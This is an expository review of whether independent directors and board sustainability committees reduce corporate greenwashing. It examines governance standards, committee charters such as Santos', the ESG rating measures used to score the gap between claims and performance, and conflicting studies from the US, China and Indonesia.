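# Independent Directors and Sustainability Committees as Checks on Greenwashing

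## What boards, independent directors and sustainability committees are meant to check

Shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee a company and its managers. Many large companies now give most board seats to independent directors, who hold no executive job at the company and have no material tie to it. Some have also set up a sustainability committee, a subgroup of the board responsible for environmental or social matters, which many academic studies call a corporate social responsibility (CSR) committee. Both arrangements are meant partly to keep a company's environmental claims in line with its environmental record. It is disputed whether they do this or mostly approve reports that would have been much the same without them.

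Committees and independent directors are generally linked more consistently to fuller reporting than to cleaner operations. In *Governing Corporate Social Responsibility Decoupling*, Gull, Hussain and colleagues (2022) studied listed companies in 41 countries from 2003 to 2017. They reported that the gap between reporting and performance was smaller where a committee existed, but only by 0.006 against an average gap of 0.324. Other tests, on companies in environmentally sensitive industries, mostly showed no relation between environmental governance and environmental performance. Cause and effect are even harder to establish, because companies that choose to have a committee probably already differ from those that do not.

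### What a board does, and who counts as independent

The G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance give a standard account of the board's job. The board guides strategy, reviews budgets, oversees large capital spending, chooses and if necessary replaces the chief executive, and oversees risk management and disclosure. It owes its duty to the company and the shareholders, and should take into account the interests of workers, communities and other stakeholders. Directors therefore deal with the environment mostly through legal obligations, risks to the business and the claims of outsiders, and their general duty does not require them to make the company as clean as possible.

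Non-executive directors know less about the company than the managers they oversee. The OECD acknowledges this and recommends that they have access to people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and to outside advice at the company's expense.

Independence has no single definition. The listing rules of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) require a majority of directors to be independent, and the board must determine that each of them has no material relationship with the company. Directors are automatically disqualified if, for example, they were employed by the company within the last three years, received more than $120,000 in direct pay from it (other than directors' fees) in any twelve months of that period, or have certain ties to its auditor. Owning a lot of shares does not by itself disqualify a director, since the exchange's concern is independence from management. A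 company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes need not have an independent majority.

The British test is wider. White & Case's *Comparison of 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code and 2024 UK Corporate Governance Code* (2024) reproduces the list of circumstances likely to impair independence, including employment by the company within the past five years, a material business relationship within the past three, close family ties to directors or senior staff, representing a significant shareholder, and more than nine years on the board. At least half the board, excluding the chair, should be independent. A board may still call a director independent despite one of these circumstances if it explains why. More generally, the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) allows a company to depart from a provision if it discloses the departure and gives its reasons.

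These differences affect any count of independent directors. Someone who left the company's payroll four years ago passes the American employment test but fails the British one. A director in her twelfth year also meets the American standard but not the British one on length of service. Gull and colleagues used a looser rule than either and treated every non-executive committee member as independent. By that rule, 89.8% of the committee seats in their sample were independent, but the rule would also count a chief executive who retired last month and stayed on as a non-executive director.

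A more basic limit is that all these tests concern only a director's ties to the company, its managers and sometimes its big shareholders. They do not assess whether the director understands emissions data or would object to an inflated claim that raised the share price.

### What a committee's mandate gives it

A committee has whatever powers the board writes into its mandate, which is usually a short charter. These powers range in strength from information, the weakest, through advice and approval to veto.

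At a minimum, a committee needs information. The *Risk and Sustainability Committee Charter* of Evolution Mining, an Australian gold producer, allows the committee to seek any information it requires from any officer or employee. The *Safety and Sustainability Committee Charter* (2024) of Santos, an Australian oil and gas company, sets out the flow of information in more detail. The committee meets four times a year. It receives reports on any significant incident, reviews performance and material risks at every meeting, reviews the company's annual public reporting, and monitors progress towards the board's targets. It may also appoint independent experts to advise it or to audit the company's management system.

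The Santos committee makes recommendations to the board, and its charter rules out delegating executive power to it. Evolution Mining's committee likewise refers all its recommendations to the board for approval. Under BHP's *Sustainability Committee Charter*, the mining company's committee reviews data on performance against public environmental targets, but a different committee, Risk and Audit, approves the yearly plan for auditing health, safety and environmental matters.

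Boards can give committees more power than this. The NYSE requires a listed company's compensation committee to determine and approve the chief executive's pay, either alone or together with the other independent directors, but it need only make recommendations on other executives' pay. A sustainability committee with approval power would itself sign off the environmental report, and one with a veto could stop a report or project that managers, or even the rest of the board, wanted to go ahead. Santos' committee has neither power. The OECD's principles also lean against a veto, since they have committees monitor and advise while the whole board stays responsible for decisions unless the law provides otherwise.

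A charter also sets a committee's membership. At Santos, the members include at least three non-executive directors and the managing director, who runs the company. The committee's chair sets the agenda jointly with the executive responsible for sustainability. This is convenient, and probably necessary for a committee that meets quarterly, but it means that an executive whose work the committee reviews helps decide what it discusses.

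Gull and colleagues found sustainability committees in 26.3% of their observations. These committees had between four and five members on average, who had served about three and a half years. The researchers identified committees by words in their names, including "safety", "health", "ethics" and "human resources" as well as "sustainability", so some may have had little to do with the environment.

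### Greenwashing and decoupling

Greenwashing means presenting a company as environmentally better than its performance warrants, such as when a paint maker advertises "low-carbon" factories while their emissions per litre are rising. Lawyers tend to use a narrower definition. The Australian law firm Hamilton Locke, in *Practical implications*, describes greenwashing as misleading claims about the environmental credentials of goods or services, so the effect on the audience is what matters most.

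Decoupling is the academic term for a mismatch, in either direction, between what a company reports and what it does. It covers the paint maker, but also a chemicals company that halves its solvent emissions and leaves the project out of its report to avoid drawing shareholders' attention to the cost. Gull and colleagues cite research on both kinds of firm and note that a mismatch can arise unintentionally. Decoupling is therefore broader than greenwashing. A study may link committees to less decoupling when the only change is that companies that underreported their good work have begun to report more of it.

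### The path of a claim

The climate targets that Santos announced in December 2020 are a useful example of how an environmental claim reaches the public, because a court later examined them. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, Santos told investors that it would cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions (those from its own operations and from the energy it buys) by 26–30% by 2030 and to net zero by 2040. It published a "Net Zero Roadmap" in support and described natural gas as "clean energy" and "clean fuel".

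In a large company, an environmental claim typically starts with managers. Staff collect figures from the sites, planners estimate what future projects will save, and communications staff choose the wording. These people know the most about the claim, and their own standing may depend on how good it looks. The draft then goes to the sustainability committee, if its remit covers such claims. The committee comments, and its chair reports to the next board meeting. The audit committee may also look at the figures. The board then approves the document for publication or sends it back.

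Whether the committee is meant to review a claim depends partly on where the claim appears. Bednall (2026), in *Santos successfully defends ACCR greenwashing allegations*, lists the investor day presentation, the 2020 annual report and a 2021 climate report as the documents that carried the disputed statements. An annual report falls within the "annual public or statutory reporting" that Santos' present charter requires the committee to review. Investor slides are less clearly covered, although the committee's duty to review major initiatives and long-term strategies might extend to the targets behind them. An earlier version, Santos' *Environment, Health, Safety and Sustainability Committee Charter* (2020), was approved on 15 December 2020, the same month as the announcement, and also limited the committee to functions that the board had delegated. The charters are not evidence of what the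 committee did with these targets.

Along this path there are three points at which a check could work.

The cheapest way to close the gap between a company's claims and its performance is to scale back the claims. A director who reads the draft can ask managers to remove the word "clean" or to state which emissions a target leaves out. Directors need only the power to advise, provided the draft arrives in time and the board listens. The company pollutes as much as before, but it no longer overstates its performance. Too much caution leads a company to report less than it has achieved, which is also a form of decoupling.

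Improving environmental performance is much harder, because it means spending money on equipment or giving up a profitable project. Large capital decisions belong to the full board, so a committee that can only recommend has to persuade the board to approve the spending. Any effect on emissions may also take years to appear, so a study that compares committees and emissions in the same year could miss it.

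The third check is to verify the data. The OECD recommends that companies with a public sustainability target regularly disclose reliable metrics on their progress. It also recommends that countries consider phasing in annual assurance by an independent outsider, starting if necessary with important figures such as greenhouse gas emissions. Verification works well for last year's emissions but helps less with a promise about 2040 or the word "clean", and the Santos case was largely about promises and wording of this kind.

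The Federal Court of Australia dismissed that case in full at first instance on 17 February 2026. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility, which campaigns on corporate conduct as a shareholder, had sued in 2021. The greenwashing remains alleged and unproven, and Eco-Business' *The real lesson from Australia's first major greenwashing case* described an appeal as still to be heard. According to JD Supra's *Federal Court of Australia dismisses landmark greenwashing case against Santos*, courts are likely to look closely at the expert evidence behind a target and at how the board considered it, and a robust internal process will support the inference that the company had reasonable grounds. This rewards careful boards, but it may also reward boards that merely keep good records, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

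### Two accounts of why companies have them

Most studies start from agency theory, in which managers run the company on behalf of its owners but have different interests. Under this theory, managers gain from overstating the company's environmental performance, for example through a better reputation, but the company loses trust and perhaps market value if the overstatement comes to light. Outside directors do not share the managers' gain, and a reputation for serving on the boards of responsible companies helps them win further board seats. A sustainability committee focuses their attention by giving a few people a specific task. On this view, independent directors and committees are substantive governance, meaning that they change what the company does.

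Each step can fail. The step about losses seems to me the most doubtful, and Gull and colleagues rely heavily on it. They treat decoupling as an agency problem because earlier research found that it destroys shareholder value. If an exaggeration is never detected, or costs little when it is, shareholders may be content with it, and a director loyal to them has no strong reason to object. The step about information can fail because directors see largely what managers send them.

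According to the legitimacy account, companies need acceptance from regulators, investors and the public, so they adopt governance structures that make them look responsible. A sustainability committee or a board with many independent members is a visible and easy way to signal good intentions. This is symbolic governance, which changes appearances but not operations. Gull and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, citing earlier work which suggests that some companies set up a committee as window-dressing. It can happen without cynicism, because diligent directors may have a limited mandate and only four meetings a year.

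The two accounts predict different things:

| | Agency account | Legitimacy account |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | More accurate: inflated claims come out and bad news goes in, so the total amount may rise or fall | More of it, especially the favourable kind |
| Emissions | Lower, after a delay, than they would otherwise have been | No different |
| Gap between them | Smaller, whether the company had overstated or understated | Wider at companies that overstate; smaller at companies that understate, through extra reporting alone |

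The last row shows a difficulty for studies that measure only the gap between disclosure and performance. In Gull and colleagues' sample, the average company scored lower on disclosure than on performance, which they interpret as understatement. At such a company, a purely symbolic committee that produced a longer report would narrow the gap, just as a substantive one would.

Gull and colleagues measured the gap as disclosure minus performance, and the committee was associated with a fall of 0.006 in that number. They present this as a reduction in decoupling, which is true for a company that overstates its performance, because a fall brings disclosure and performance closer together. But their average company was already below zero, so a fall moves the two slightly further apart.

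Emissions are a better way to tell the two accounts apart, because only the agency account predicts that they will change. A simple comparison could still mislead. A company that has already decided to cut its emissions may set up a committee to manage the work, and its emissions would then fall whether or not the committee checked anything.

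## How the gap between claims and performance is scored

Researchers who study thousands of companies cannot check every environmental claim against what happens at the plants, so they use ratings. They score a company's claims and its conduct separately, and the difference between the two scores is the gap. Many studies of boards try to explain this gap, so a flaw in either score also affects their findings about directors.

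The same rating appears in this research under the names Asset4, Refinitiv and LSEG. Thomson Reuters offered it as Asset4, it later became the Refinitiv ESG score, and the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) acquired Refinitiv's ESG data in 2021. Researchers disagree on what it measures. Gull and colleagues use it to measure a company's performance, while others use it to measure the company's claims.

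### The main measures

The simplest gap score is a subtraction:

Gap = disclosure score − performance score

Gull and colleagues calculated the gap by subtracting a company's Asset4 score for the previous year from its Bloomberg disclosure score, which rates how much the company reports. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and a positive gap suggests greenwashing. They report the gap on a scale where 1 equals 100 points. The average was −0.324, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the companies were spread, was 0.133. Zero is therefore about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, so only a small minority of companies can have had a positive gap.

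It would be strange if nearly every large listed company were too modest about its record. The scales offer a likelier explanation. For each item that it rates, LSEG (2026) ranks a company against others in its industry or country:

Score = (companies with a worse value + half of the companies with the same value) ÷ all companies with a value

The rank-based performance score counts the company itself among those with the same value. These scores average exactly one half across the group, however well or badly the group performs. The average score for the amount of reporting is not fixed in this way. Subtracting one score from the other therefore mixes a company's rank within its group with a measure of how much it reports.

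The usual remedy is to put both ratings on a common scale before subtracting:

Peer-relative gap = (disclosure − peer average) ÷ standard deviation among peers − (performance − peer average) ÷ standard deviation among peers

Yu, Luu and Chen (2020), in *Greenwashing in environmental, social and governance disclosures*, built peer-relative scores for 1,925 large companies in several countries to find those that publish large quantities of ESG data but perform poorly. The scores can be used to identify such companies, but not exaggeration shared equally by a whole peer group, because each group's scores average zero by construction. If every cement maker inflated its reporting by the same amount, none of their scores would change.

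Ghitti, Gianfrate and Palma (2023), in *The agency of greenwashing*, compared promises with outcomes at the 500 largest listed American companies between 2012 and 2017. One of their measures is:

Gap = commitment-based rating − externally checked rating

The commitment-based rating was Refinitiv's score, because it gives credit for commitments as well as results. The checked rating was *Newsweek*'s Green score, whose method a panel of independent experts reviewed. A company with 60 from Refinitiv and 40 from *Newsweek* has a gap of 20, and the average gap was 17.3. A second measure subtracts Refinitiv's scandal-adjusted score, which Refinitiv lowers after bad news coverage, from its ordinary score. The average gap on this measure was 10.4, but a company can have a small gap simply because journalists ignore it.

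Another of their measures uses regulators' penalties, which they took from Violation Tracker, a database run by the American non-profit Good Jobs First:

Greenwasher = 1 if the company's rating is above the industry median and regulators penalised it for an environmental violation that year; otherwise 0

Stricter versions require more violations, or larger total fines, than the industry median. About 8% of the observations met the test for the number of violations. Penalties have the advantage of not depending on a rating agency, but most greenhouse gas emissions are legal, and a company can exaggerate its record for years without breaking an environmental rule.

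Their last measure is disagreement between raters. For each pair of raters, it compares the company's percentile ranks:

Disagreement = |rank with rater A − rank with rater B| ÷ √2

Ghitti and colleagues averaged the disagreement between raters over three pairs, formed from *Newsweek*, Refinitiv and S&P. A company at the 25th percentile with one rater and the 45th with another scores 0.14, the sample average. This is the weakest of the measures as evidence of greenwashing. It doesn't distinguish companies that understate their performance from those that overstate it. Raters can also disagree about a completely candid company because, as Ghitti and colleagues acknowledge, they differ in what they cover, how they measure it and what weight they give it.

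### One company, three verdicts

Larkfield, a hypothetical paint maker, has a disclosure score of 45 and a performance rating of 60. Its peers average 30 for disclosure and 62 for performance, with a standard deviation of 10 on each, and the median performance rating is also 62. This year a regulator fined Larkfield for dumping solvent.

Simple subtraction gives Larkfield a gap of 45 − 60 = −15, so it appears to understate its performance. On the peer-relative measure, its disclosure is 1.5 standard deviations above its peers' average and its performance is 0.2 below, which gives a gap of 1.7 and makes it look like a clear greenwasher.

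Despite the fine, Larkfield again does not count as a greenwasher under the violations measure, because its rating is below the industry median and only a company with a high rating can count as one.

### Negative gaps and shrinking gaps

A company has a negative gap when its performance score is higher than its disclosure score. It may be hiding good work, which researchers call brownwashing or greenhushing, or the two scales may not match. In either case, a fall in the gap score, such as the small overall fall linked to committees, widens the gap.

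Gull and colleagues also ran separate models for negative and positive gaps. Having a committee was associated with a fall of 0.018 in the negative gaps and 0.016 in the positive ones. The positive gaps therefore narrowed, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. The negative gaps widened, since they moved further below zero, assuming the researchers kept the minus sign, as their description of cutting the variable off at zero implies. Their conclusion that committees reduce the gap whatever its sign is therefore right only for the positive gaps.

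A company can shrink a positive gap by disclosing less. A disclosure score reflects how much a company reports, so Larkfield could lower its score by no longer publishing its solvent emissions. If the score fell from 45 to 40 and its performance rating stayed the same, its peer-relative gap would drop from 1.7 to 1.2. Larkfield would appear to greenwash less even though the public knew less about it. A company that published embarrassing figures for the first time would raise its disclosure score and appear to greenwash more.

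### Points for having a committee

A performance rating may also give credit for the governance arrangements that researchers want to test. If a rating awards points for having a sustainability committee, part of any correlation a study finds between committees and the rating comes from how the rating is calculated.

LSEG (2022) used 186 metrics for its ESG score. Of these, 35 concern management, 12 shareholders and 9 CSR strategy, so governance makes up 30% of the list. LSEG describes the individual metrics in a glossary, which it supplies on request. The governance metrics probably include the share of independent directors and the presence of a sustainability committee, though this is unconfirmed. Gull and colleagues mention that Asset4 and Bloomberg each record whether a company has a CSR committee, but a database can record something without counting it towards a score.

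The evidence is firmer that LSEG gives points for policies. It scores yes-or-no questions as 1 or 0, and its own example is whether a company has a water efficiency policy. A publicly disclosed policy earns a 1, even if the company has not yet saved any water. An emissions reduction policy also counts in a company's favour. A committee could therefore raise the performance rating just by approving policies.

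Under LSEG's ranking formula, forming a sustainability committee raises a company's score on that item by about half the scale, however common committees are. Suppose that 26 of 100 companies have a committee. A company without one scores 0.37. If it forms one, 73 companies rank below it and 27, including itself, are tied, so its score rises to 0.865.

According to LSEG, between 70 and 170 of the metrics are relevant to any one industry. If they all had equal weight, forming a committee would raise the overall score by 0.003 to 0.007. Gull and colleagues estimated the effect of a committee at 0.006, so the points for having one could produce an effect of that size without any change in emissions.

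This calculation is rough because LSEG gives some metrics more weight than others, and Asset4 may have used different rules in the years Gull and colleagues studied. Bloomberg may also give credit for disclosing a committee, which would raise the disclosure score and offset part of the effect. Still, another of their results fits the explanation. Companies with a committee had a higher sum of the two scores but a lower difference between them, which implies a larger advantage in performance scores than in disclosure scores, but real improvements in performance would produce the same pattern.

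Suppose Larkfield forms a committee that adopts four new policies, and LSEG counts all five items. If 100 equally weighted metrics apply to its industry, each item adds about half a point, and Larkfield's rating rises from 60 to 62.5. Suppose also that its emissions, its disclosure score and its peers' ratings stay the same, and the regulator fines it again.

| Measure | Before | After | Apparent result |
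|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure minus performance | −15 | −17.5 | A lower number, but further from zero |
| Peer-relative gap | 1.7 | 1.45 | Less greenwashing |
| High rating plus a violation | 0 | 1 | Larkfield becomes a greenwasher |

Larkfield's classification on the violations measure changes because its rating is now above the median of 62. Both this measure and the one that subtracts *Newsweek*'s score treat the Refinitiv rating as the company's claim, so points for good governance count against the company.

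Independent directors can have the same effect. If Larkfield replaced two insiders with independent directors and moved from the 30th to the 80th percentile of its country for board independence, its Refinitiv score would rise by half a point on the same assumptions. Against a *Newsweek* score of 40, its gap would widen from 20 to 20.5. The *Newsweek* score would not change, because it covers only the environment, while the Refinitiv score includes governance. Ghitti and colleagues found that companies with more independent directors greenwash more, and some of that association may result from how the gap is calculated. In a study that used the Refinitiv score to measure performance, the same half point would narrow the gap.

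### Changing the rating on the same companies

In the preprint *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) tested how much the choice of rating matters. They measured the 2023 gaps of 200 large European companies, 50 each from energy, materials, industrials and utilities. The claim was the company's grade from CDP (originally the Carbon Disclosure Project), which scores answers to a climate questionnaire. They converted the grades to numbers, from 8 for an A to 0 for an F. Performance was the company's Scope 1 and 2 emissions per unit of revenue, with the sign reversed so that a higher number is better. They then standardised both within each sector and subtracted performance from the claim, as in the peer-relative formula above.

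Scoring performance by emissions avoids giving points for committees or policies. But a steelmaker that doubles its prices halves its emissions per euro of sales without cutting any emissions. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki chose 2023 partly because the energy crisis had distorted the revenue and emissions data for 2022.

They then recalculated the gap for the same 200 companies, replacing the CDP grade with LSEG's environmental score and leaving the emissions figures unchanged. The two gaps had a correlation of only 0.54. Even this overstates the agreement between the raters, because both gaps use the same emissions figures. Two claim ratings unrelated to each other or to emissions would still produce gaps with a correlation of 0.5.

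The explanations for the gap changed as well:

| Company characteristic | Effect on the gap, CDP grade as claim | Effect on the gap, LSEG score as claim |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a leading national share index | +0.78 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Supporter of the TCFD climate reporting framework | +0.86 | +0.93 |
| Greater use of renewable energy | −0.31 | −0.26 |
| More environmental capital spending | −0.22 | −0.12 (not significant) |

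The figures for renewable energy and capital spending are for an increase of one standard deviation. When the gap was calculated with the CDP grade, membership of an index such as the FTSE 100 or the DAX 40 looked like one of the strongest predictors of greenwashing, which could have been taken as evidence that prominent companies are under pressure to look green. The effect disappeared when the LSEG score was used instead, and the share of the variation in the gap that the model explained, adjusted for the number of variables, fell from 23.5% to 8.7%.

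Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki regard renewable energy as the most robust finding because it held when they changed the rating. This is partly to be expected, since renewable electricity tends to reduce Scope 2 emissions, which are already in the performance half of the gap, and they did not change that half. The TCFD result also held, but they treat its size with caution because only 19 of the 200 companies were not TCFD supporters.

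Their main model leaves out the share of independent directors, but in an alternative version, a higher share was weakly associated with a smaller gap. They did not repeat that version with the LSEG score, so it is unclear whether the association would hold with that score.

The comparison covers one year and one group of large, carbon-intensive companies, and it leaves out emissions from suppliers and customers, which are often most of the total. It also includes only two ratings, and LSEG has since added another with a different design. According to ESG Today's *LSEG Launches New Sustainability Ratings and Analytics Solutions Suite*, LSEG's new ESG scores run from 0 to 5 and use 220 indicators. The comparison doesn't establish whether CDP or LSEG is more accurate, which Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki point out would take a measure of performance independent of every rating provider.

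## Whether independent directors narrow the gap

Researchers disagree about whether independent directors reduce greenwashing. Two studies, one of large companies around the world and one of Chinese companies, found less greenwashing where boards had more independent directors. Two others, one of the largest American companies and one of mainly manufacturing companies in 58 countries, found more. A small Indonesian study found no clear relation. These results conflict less than they seem to, because one team measures a company's performance with a rating that another team uses to measure its claims.

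### Less greenwashing

Much of the ESG data companies publish is unaudited, which gives managers room to mislead. Yu and colleagues expected managers to mislead less when more people were watching, and they examined several kinds of scrutiny in 47 countries and territories. Independent directors and institutional investors, such as pension funds, watch the company directly. The public can watch too, and they reasoned that people in less corrupt countries find it easier to speak up about greenwashing. A company listed on a foreign exchange as well as a domestic one also faces more scrutiny.

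All four went with lower greenwashing scores, and independent directors and institutional investors had the strongest effects. This supports the agency account.

However, a company can also lower its score by disclosing less, which could account for some of the reduction. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that shareholders may press companies not to disclose more, and a director who serves those shareholders might well agree.

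Ma and Ahmad, in *Do board characteristics impact greenwashing?*, also found that Chinese listed companies with a larger share of independent directors greenwashed less between 2014 and 2023. They define greenwashing as the difference between ESG disclosure and ESG performance. It was also lower at companies where more directors were women or had foreign experience.

Outside checks on green claims are weak in China, so the board may matter more there. According to Ma and Ahmad, Chinese companies have had to publish CSR information since 2008, but no official guide sets standards for environmental claims. The advertising law sets the fine for a false advertisement at two to three times its cost, and few companies have paid one for greenwashing.

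### More greenwashing

Ghitti and colleagues found the opposite among the 500 largest American companies. They estimated how each of their six measures of greenwashing varied with the share of independent directors, allowing for industry, year, company size, debt, profitability, market-to-book ratio and use of the GRI reporting standards. The main sample had 2,060 observations, each of one company in one year. Five of the six measures rose with independence:

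| Measure of greenwashing | Average | Change with ten points more independence |
|---|---|---|
| Refinitiv rating minus *Newsweek* score | 17.3 points | +2.2 points |
| Refinitiv rating before minus after scandals | 10.4 points | +0.8 points |
| High rating and any environmental violation | 10% of observations | +2.2 percentage points |
| High rating and more violations than the industry median | 8% | +2.0 percentage points |
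| High rating and larger fines than the industry median | 8% | +1.9 percentage points |
| Disagreement between raters | 0.14 | +0.002 (not significant) |

On the violation measures, which are the easiest to interpret, a ten-point increase in board independence raises the average chance that a firm counts as a greenwasher in a given year from about 10% to about 12%.

Ten points is about one seat, since these boards had 11 members on average. The average board was already 85% independent, and the middle half of the observations lay between 80% and 92%. The comparison is therefore mostly between boards with about two members who are not independent and boards with about one, presumably the chief executive. We can learn little from it about what happens when a board full of managers appoints its first outsiders.

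Ghitti and colleagues checked whether carbon emissions could explain the result, because heavy polluters might have particular kinds of board. When they controlled for the two-year change in emissions and whether the company was headquartered in a Democratic state, the effect of ten points on the gap with *Newsweek* rose to about 3 points.

Greenwashers in the sample were also worth less on the stock market. Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with its book value, averaged 1.68 across the sample but was 0.21 to 0.24 lower, or roughly 13%, at companies that combined a high rating with violations. This gives some support to the step in the agency account that looked most doubtful, that exaggeration costs shareholders money. But if it does, independent directors should resist it, and in this sample they apparently did not. The evidence of a cost is also mixed, because the gap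 with *Newsweek* had no relation to market value, and a company with many violations may be worth less because of the fines or the pollution behind them rather than the exaggeration.

In *Talk or walk?*, Taglialatela, Miroshnychenko and colleagues studied 3,483 listed companies from 2002 to 2020. They built two indices from yes-or-no items in the Asset4 database. The practice index has 17 items, covering pollution, suppliers and products. The communication index has eight, such as publishing a sustainability report and signing the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary set of principles for business. They standardised both and subtracted practice from communication, so a positive gap means a company talks more than it acts, relative to the other companies in the sample.

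Companies with more independent boards had larger gaps in the following year. The coefficient was 0.17, which is the expected difference in the gap between a company with only independent directors and one with none. This is less than a quarter of the gap's standard deviation of 0.735. A difference of ten percentage points in the share of independent directors corresponds to about 2% of a standard deviation.

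The model also controls for the practice index, so it compares companies with the same practice score. Among these, companies whose boards were more independent ticked more of the communication boxes, but their practices were not necessarily worse.

Some items in the communication index are also odd signs of greenwashing. A company gets a point for having a CSR committee and another for having an external auditor check its sustainability report. A board that insisted on an audit because it distrusted the managers' figures would therefore widen the measured gap. A weakness of the practice index is that many of its items are self-reported.

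Taglialatela and colleagues stress that a positive gap does not have to mean misrepresentation. They interpret it as a search for "moral legitimacy", or public approval won by taking part in public debate. Miroshnychenko is less careful in *Why boardroom composition is key to getting environmental strategy right* (2023), an article for IMD, the business school where he works. He opens with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and paraphrases moral legitimacy as the wish to appear green.

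Another of their results is consistent with this. The gap was slightly smaller, by 0.03, where the chief executive also chaired the board. For a given level of practice, boards seem to talk a little more about the environment when they have more outsiders and a little less when the chief executive controls them.

This fits older research on corporate responsibility in general. Taglialatela and colleagues list eight studies in which companies with more independent boards were more responsible, and several in which they reported more fully on environmental or social matters, though results from Latin America differ. Ghitti and colleagues cite two studies in which companies with more independent boards had worse environmental or sustainability performance. Board independence seems more firmly linked to reporting than to performance.

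### Conditions that may help independent directors

Independence might work only in combination with something else. Ma and Ahmad tested this with the CSR committee, which they treated as a moderator, meaning a factor that changes the strength of another relationship. The standard form of such a test is:

Gap = a + b × independence + c × committee + d × (independence × committee) + other factors

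The committee variable is 1 if the company has a committee and 0 if not, so the effect of independence is b at companies without a committee and b + d at companies with one.

Ma and Ahmad report that the committee "negatively moderates" the relationship, which could mean either that d is negative or that the committee weakens the effect. They presumably mean that independent directors go with a larger reduction in greenwashing where a committee exists, because they take the result as evidence that committees are more than symbolic. This makes sense if a committee gives independent directors regular reports and time with the staff who produce the figures. But companies that choose both a committee and an independent board may simply care more about the environment.

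Iranda and Yuyetta (2026), in *When Good Governance Isn't Enough*, ran a similar test in Indonesia with state ownership in place of the committee. Indonesian companies have a board that manages the company and a board of commissioners that supervises it. On average, 41% of the commissioners were independent. Iranda and Yuyetta measured greenwashing as Taglialatela and colleagues did, by subtracting a practice index from a communication index.

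Independence had no significant effect by itself. The coefficient was −0.789 with a standard error of 0.656, so the data are compatible with effects from about −2.1 to 0.5, which include both a substantial reduction in greenwashing and the small increase that Taglialatela and colleagues found. The study is too small to show that independence makes no difference. It had only 160 observations from 34 companies, because most of the 966 companies on the Indonesian exchange lacked the necessary data.

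The result changed when the study separated state-owned companies from private ones. At private companies the coefficient was 0.551, which is not significantly different from zero. At state-owned companies it was significantly lower, by 2.303, which makes it about −1.75. A ten-point higher share of independent directors at a state-owned company was therefore associated with a gap about 0.18 smaller, on an index with a standard deviation of 1.02.

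Iranda and Yuyetta treat state ownership as a sign of government pressure, and conclude that independent commissioners restrain greenwashing when the government is also pressing the company. This is plausible, but state-owned companies differ from private ones in many other ways, including who appoints the commissioners. The estimate also depends on a handful of companies, so the result is suggestive but too weak to rely on.

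### Why independent directors might make things worse

Some researchers have found that independent directors increase greenwashing. This is harder to explain than a failure to stop it, and the researchers suggest several reasons.

Ghitti and colleagues favour the directors' own reputations as the explanation, since a greener image for the company may help its directors win seats elsewhere. The agency account uses the same motive to explain why outside directors restrain managers. The motive probably makes directors cautious if they expect exaggeration to come to light, and otherwise encourages them to approve a flattering report. None of the five studies tested this. Researchers could follow directors' careers to see whether those who had served at greenwashing companies gained more seats than others. They could also check whether the effect disappears among directors close to retirement,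 who have less to gain.

Outsiders may also lack information. Ghitti and colleagues cite theoretical work by Harris and Raviv, who argue that insiders should sometimes control the board because they make better use of what they know about the company. This could matter a lot on a board that is already 85% independent. If the company gives the head of operations' seat to a retired banker, the board may lose the only member, apart from the chief executive, who knows how the plants run. The remaining directors would then find it harder to spot an inflated claim. Nobody has tested this directly either, although Ma and Ahmad's result for committees roughly fits this explanation.

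Another suggestion is that many independent directors meet the formal tests of independence but side with the managers, who may have helped to choose them. This can explain why independence has no effect on greenwashing, but not why it would increase it, because replacing a manager with someone who always agrees with the managers should leave the company's claims unchanged. Measured greenwashing could still rise if the rating used to measure it gives points for independence.

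Taglialatela and colleagues have a more favourable explanation. Independent directors often come from universities, non-profit organisations or the law, so they may better understand what outsiders want to hear from the company and encourage it to communicate more. The data are consistent with this, but they did not measure directors' backgrounds or motives, so it remains an interpretation.

Ghitti and colleagues also mention research suggesting that regulation discourages independent directors from promoting sustainability, while social expectations encourage them. The Indonesian study comes closest to testing this, and its result points in the opposite direction, if state ownership is a fair measure of official pressure.

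### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Companies | Claim | Performance | With more independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 1,925 large companies, 47 countries and territories | Bloomberg disclosure score | Refinitiv (Asset4) rating | Smaller gap |
| Ma and Ahmad | Chinese listed companies | ESG disclosure | ESG performance | Smaller gap |
| Ghitti and colleagues | 500 largest American companies | Refinitiv rating | *Newsweek* score, scandals or violations | Larger gap |
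| Taglialatela and colleagues | 3,483 companies, 58 countries | Eight Refinitiv items | Seventeen Refinitiv items | Slightly larger gap |
| Iranda and Yuyetta | 34 Indonesian companies | Refinitiv communication items | Refinitiv practice items | No clear change |

The choice of measure probably matters most, because Yu and colleagues count the Refinitiv rating as performance and Ghitti and colleagues count it as the claim. If companies with more independent boards have higher Refinitiv ratings for any reason, Yu and colleagues would find a smaller gap and Ghitti and colleagues a larger one, even if neither made a statistical error. All five of the American measures that rose with independence use a Refinitiv score as the claim. The sixth, disagreement between raters, treats the raters alike and hardly changed.

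Refinitiv may award points for independence itself, but these would explain only a small part of the increase in the gap. On the rough assumptions used for Larkfield, moving from 80% to 92% independent, or from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the American sample, adds about half a point to the rating. The estimated increase in the gap with *Newsweek* for the same move is about 2.6 points. The rest could be real exaggeration, or it could come from other things that independent boards encourage and Refinitiv rewards, such as adopting and publishing policies.

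The violation measures also depend on the rating, because only a highly rated company can count as a greenwasher. About half of the companies have ratings above their industry median, and 10% of observations have both a high rating and a violation, so roughly one in five highly rated companies had a violation in a given year. If a ten-point increase in board independence raised the chance of a high rating by 11 percentage points, this alone would produce the 2.2-point increase, with no additional violations. Relating violations alone to board independence would show whether violations also increase.

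Differences between the samples explain less. Taglialatela and colleagues found a larger gap with more independent directors, even though only 57% of directors in their sample were independent on average, with a wide spread. This counts against the explanation that independence helps when it is scarce and stops helping, or starts to hurt, when nearly everyone on the board is independent, though that explanation would fit the American result.

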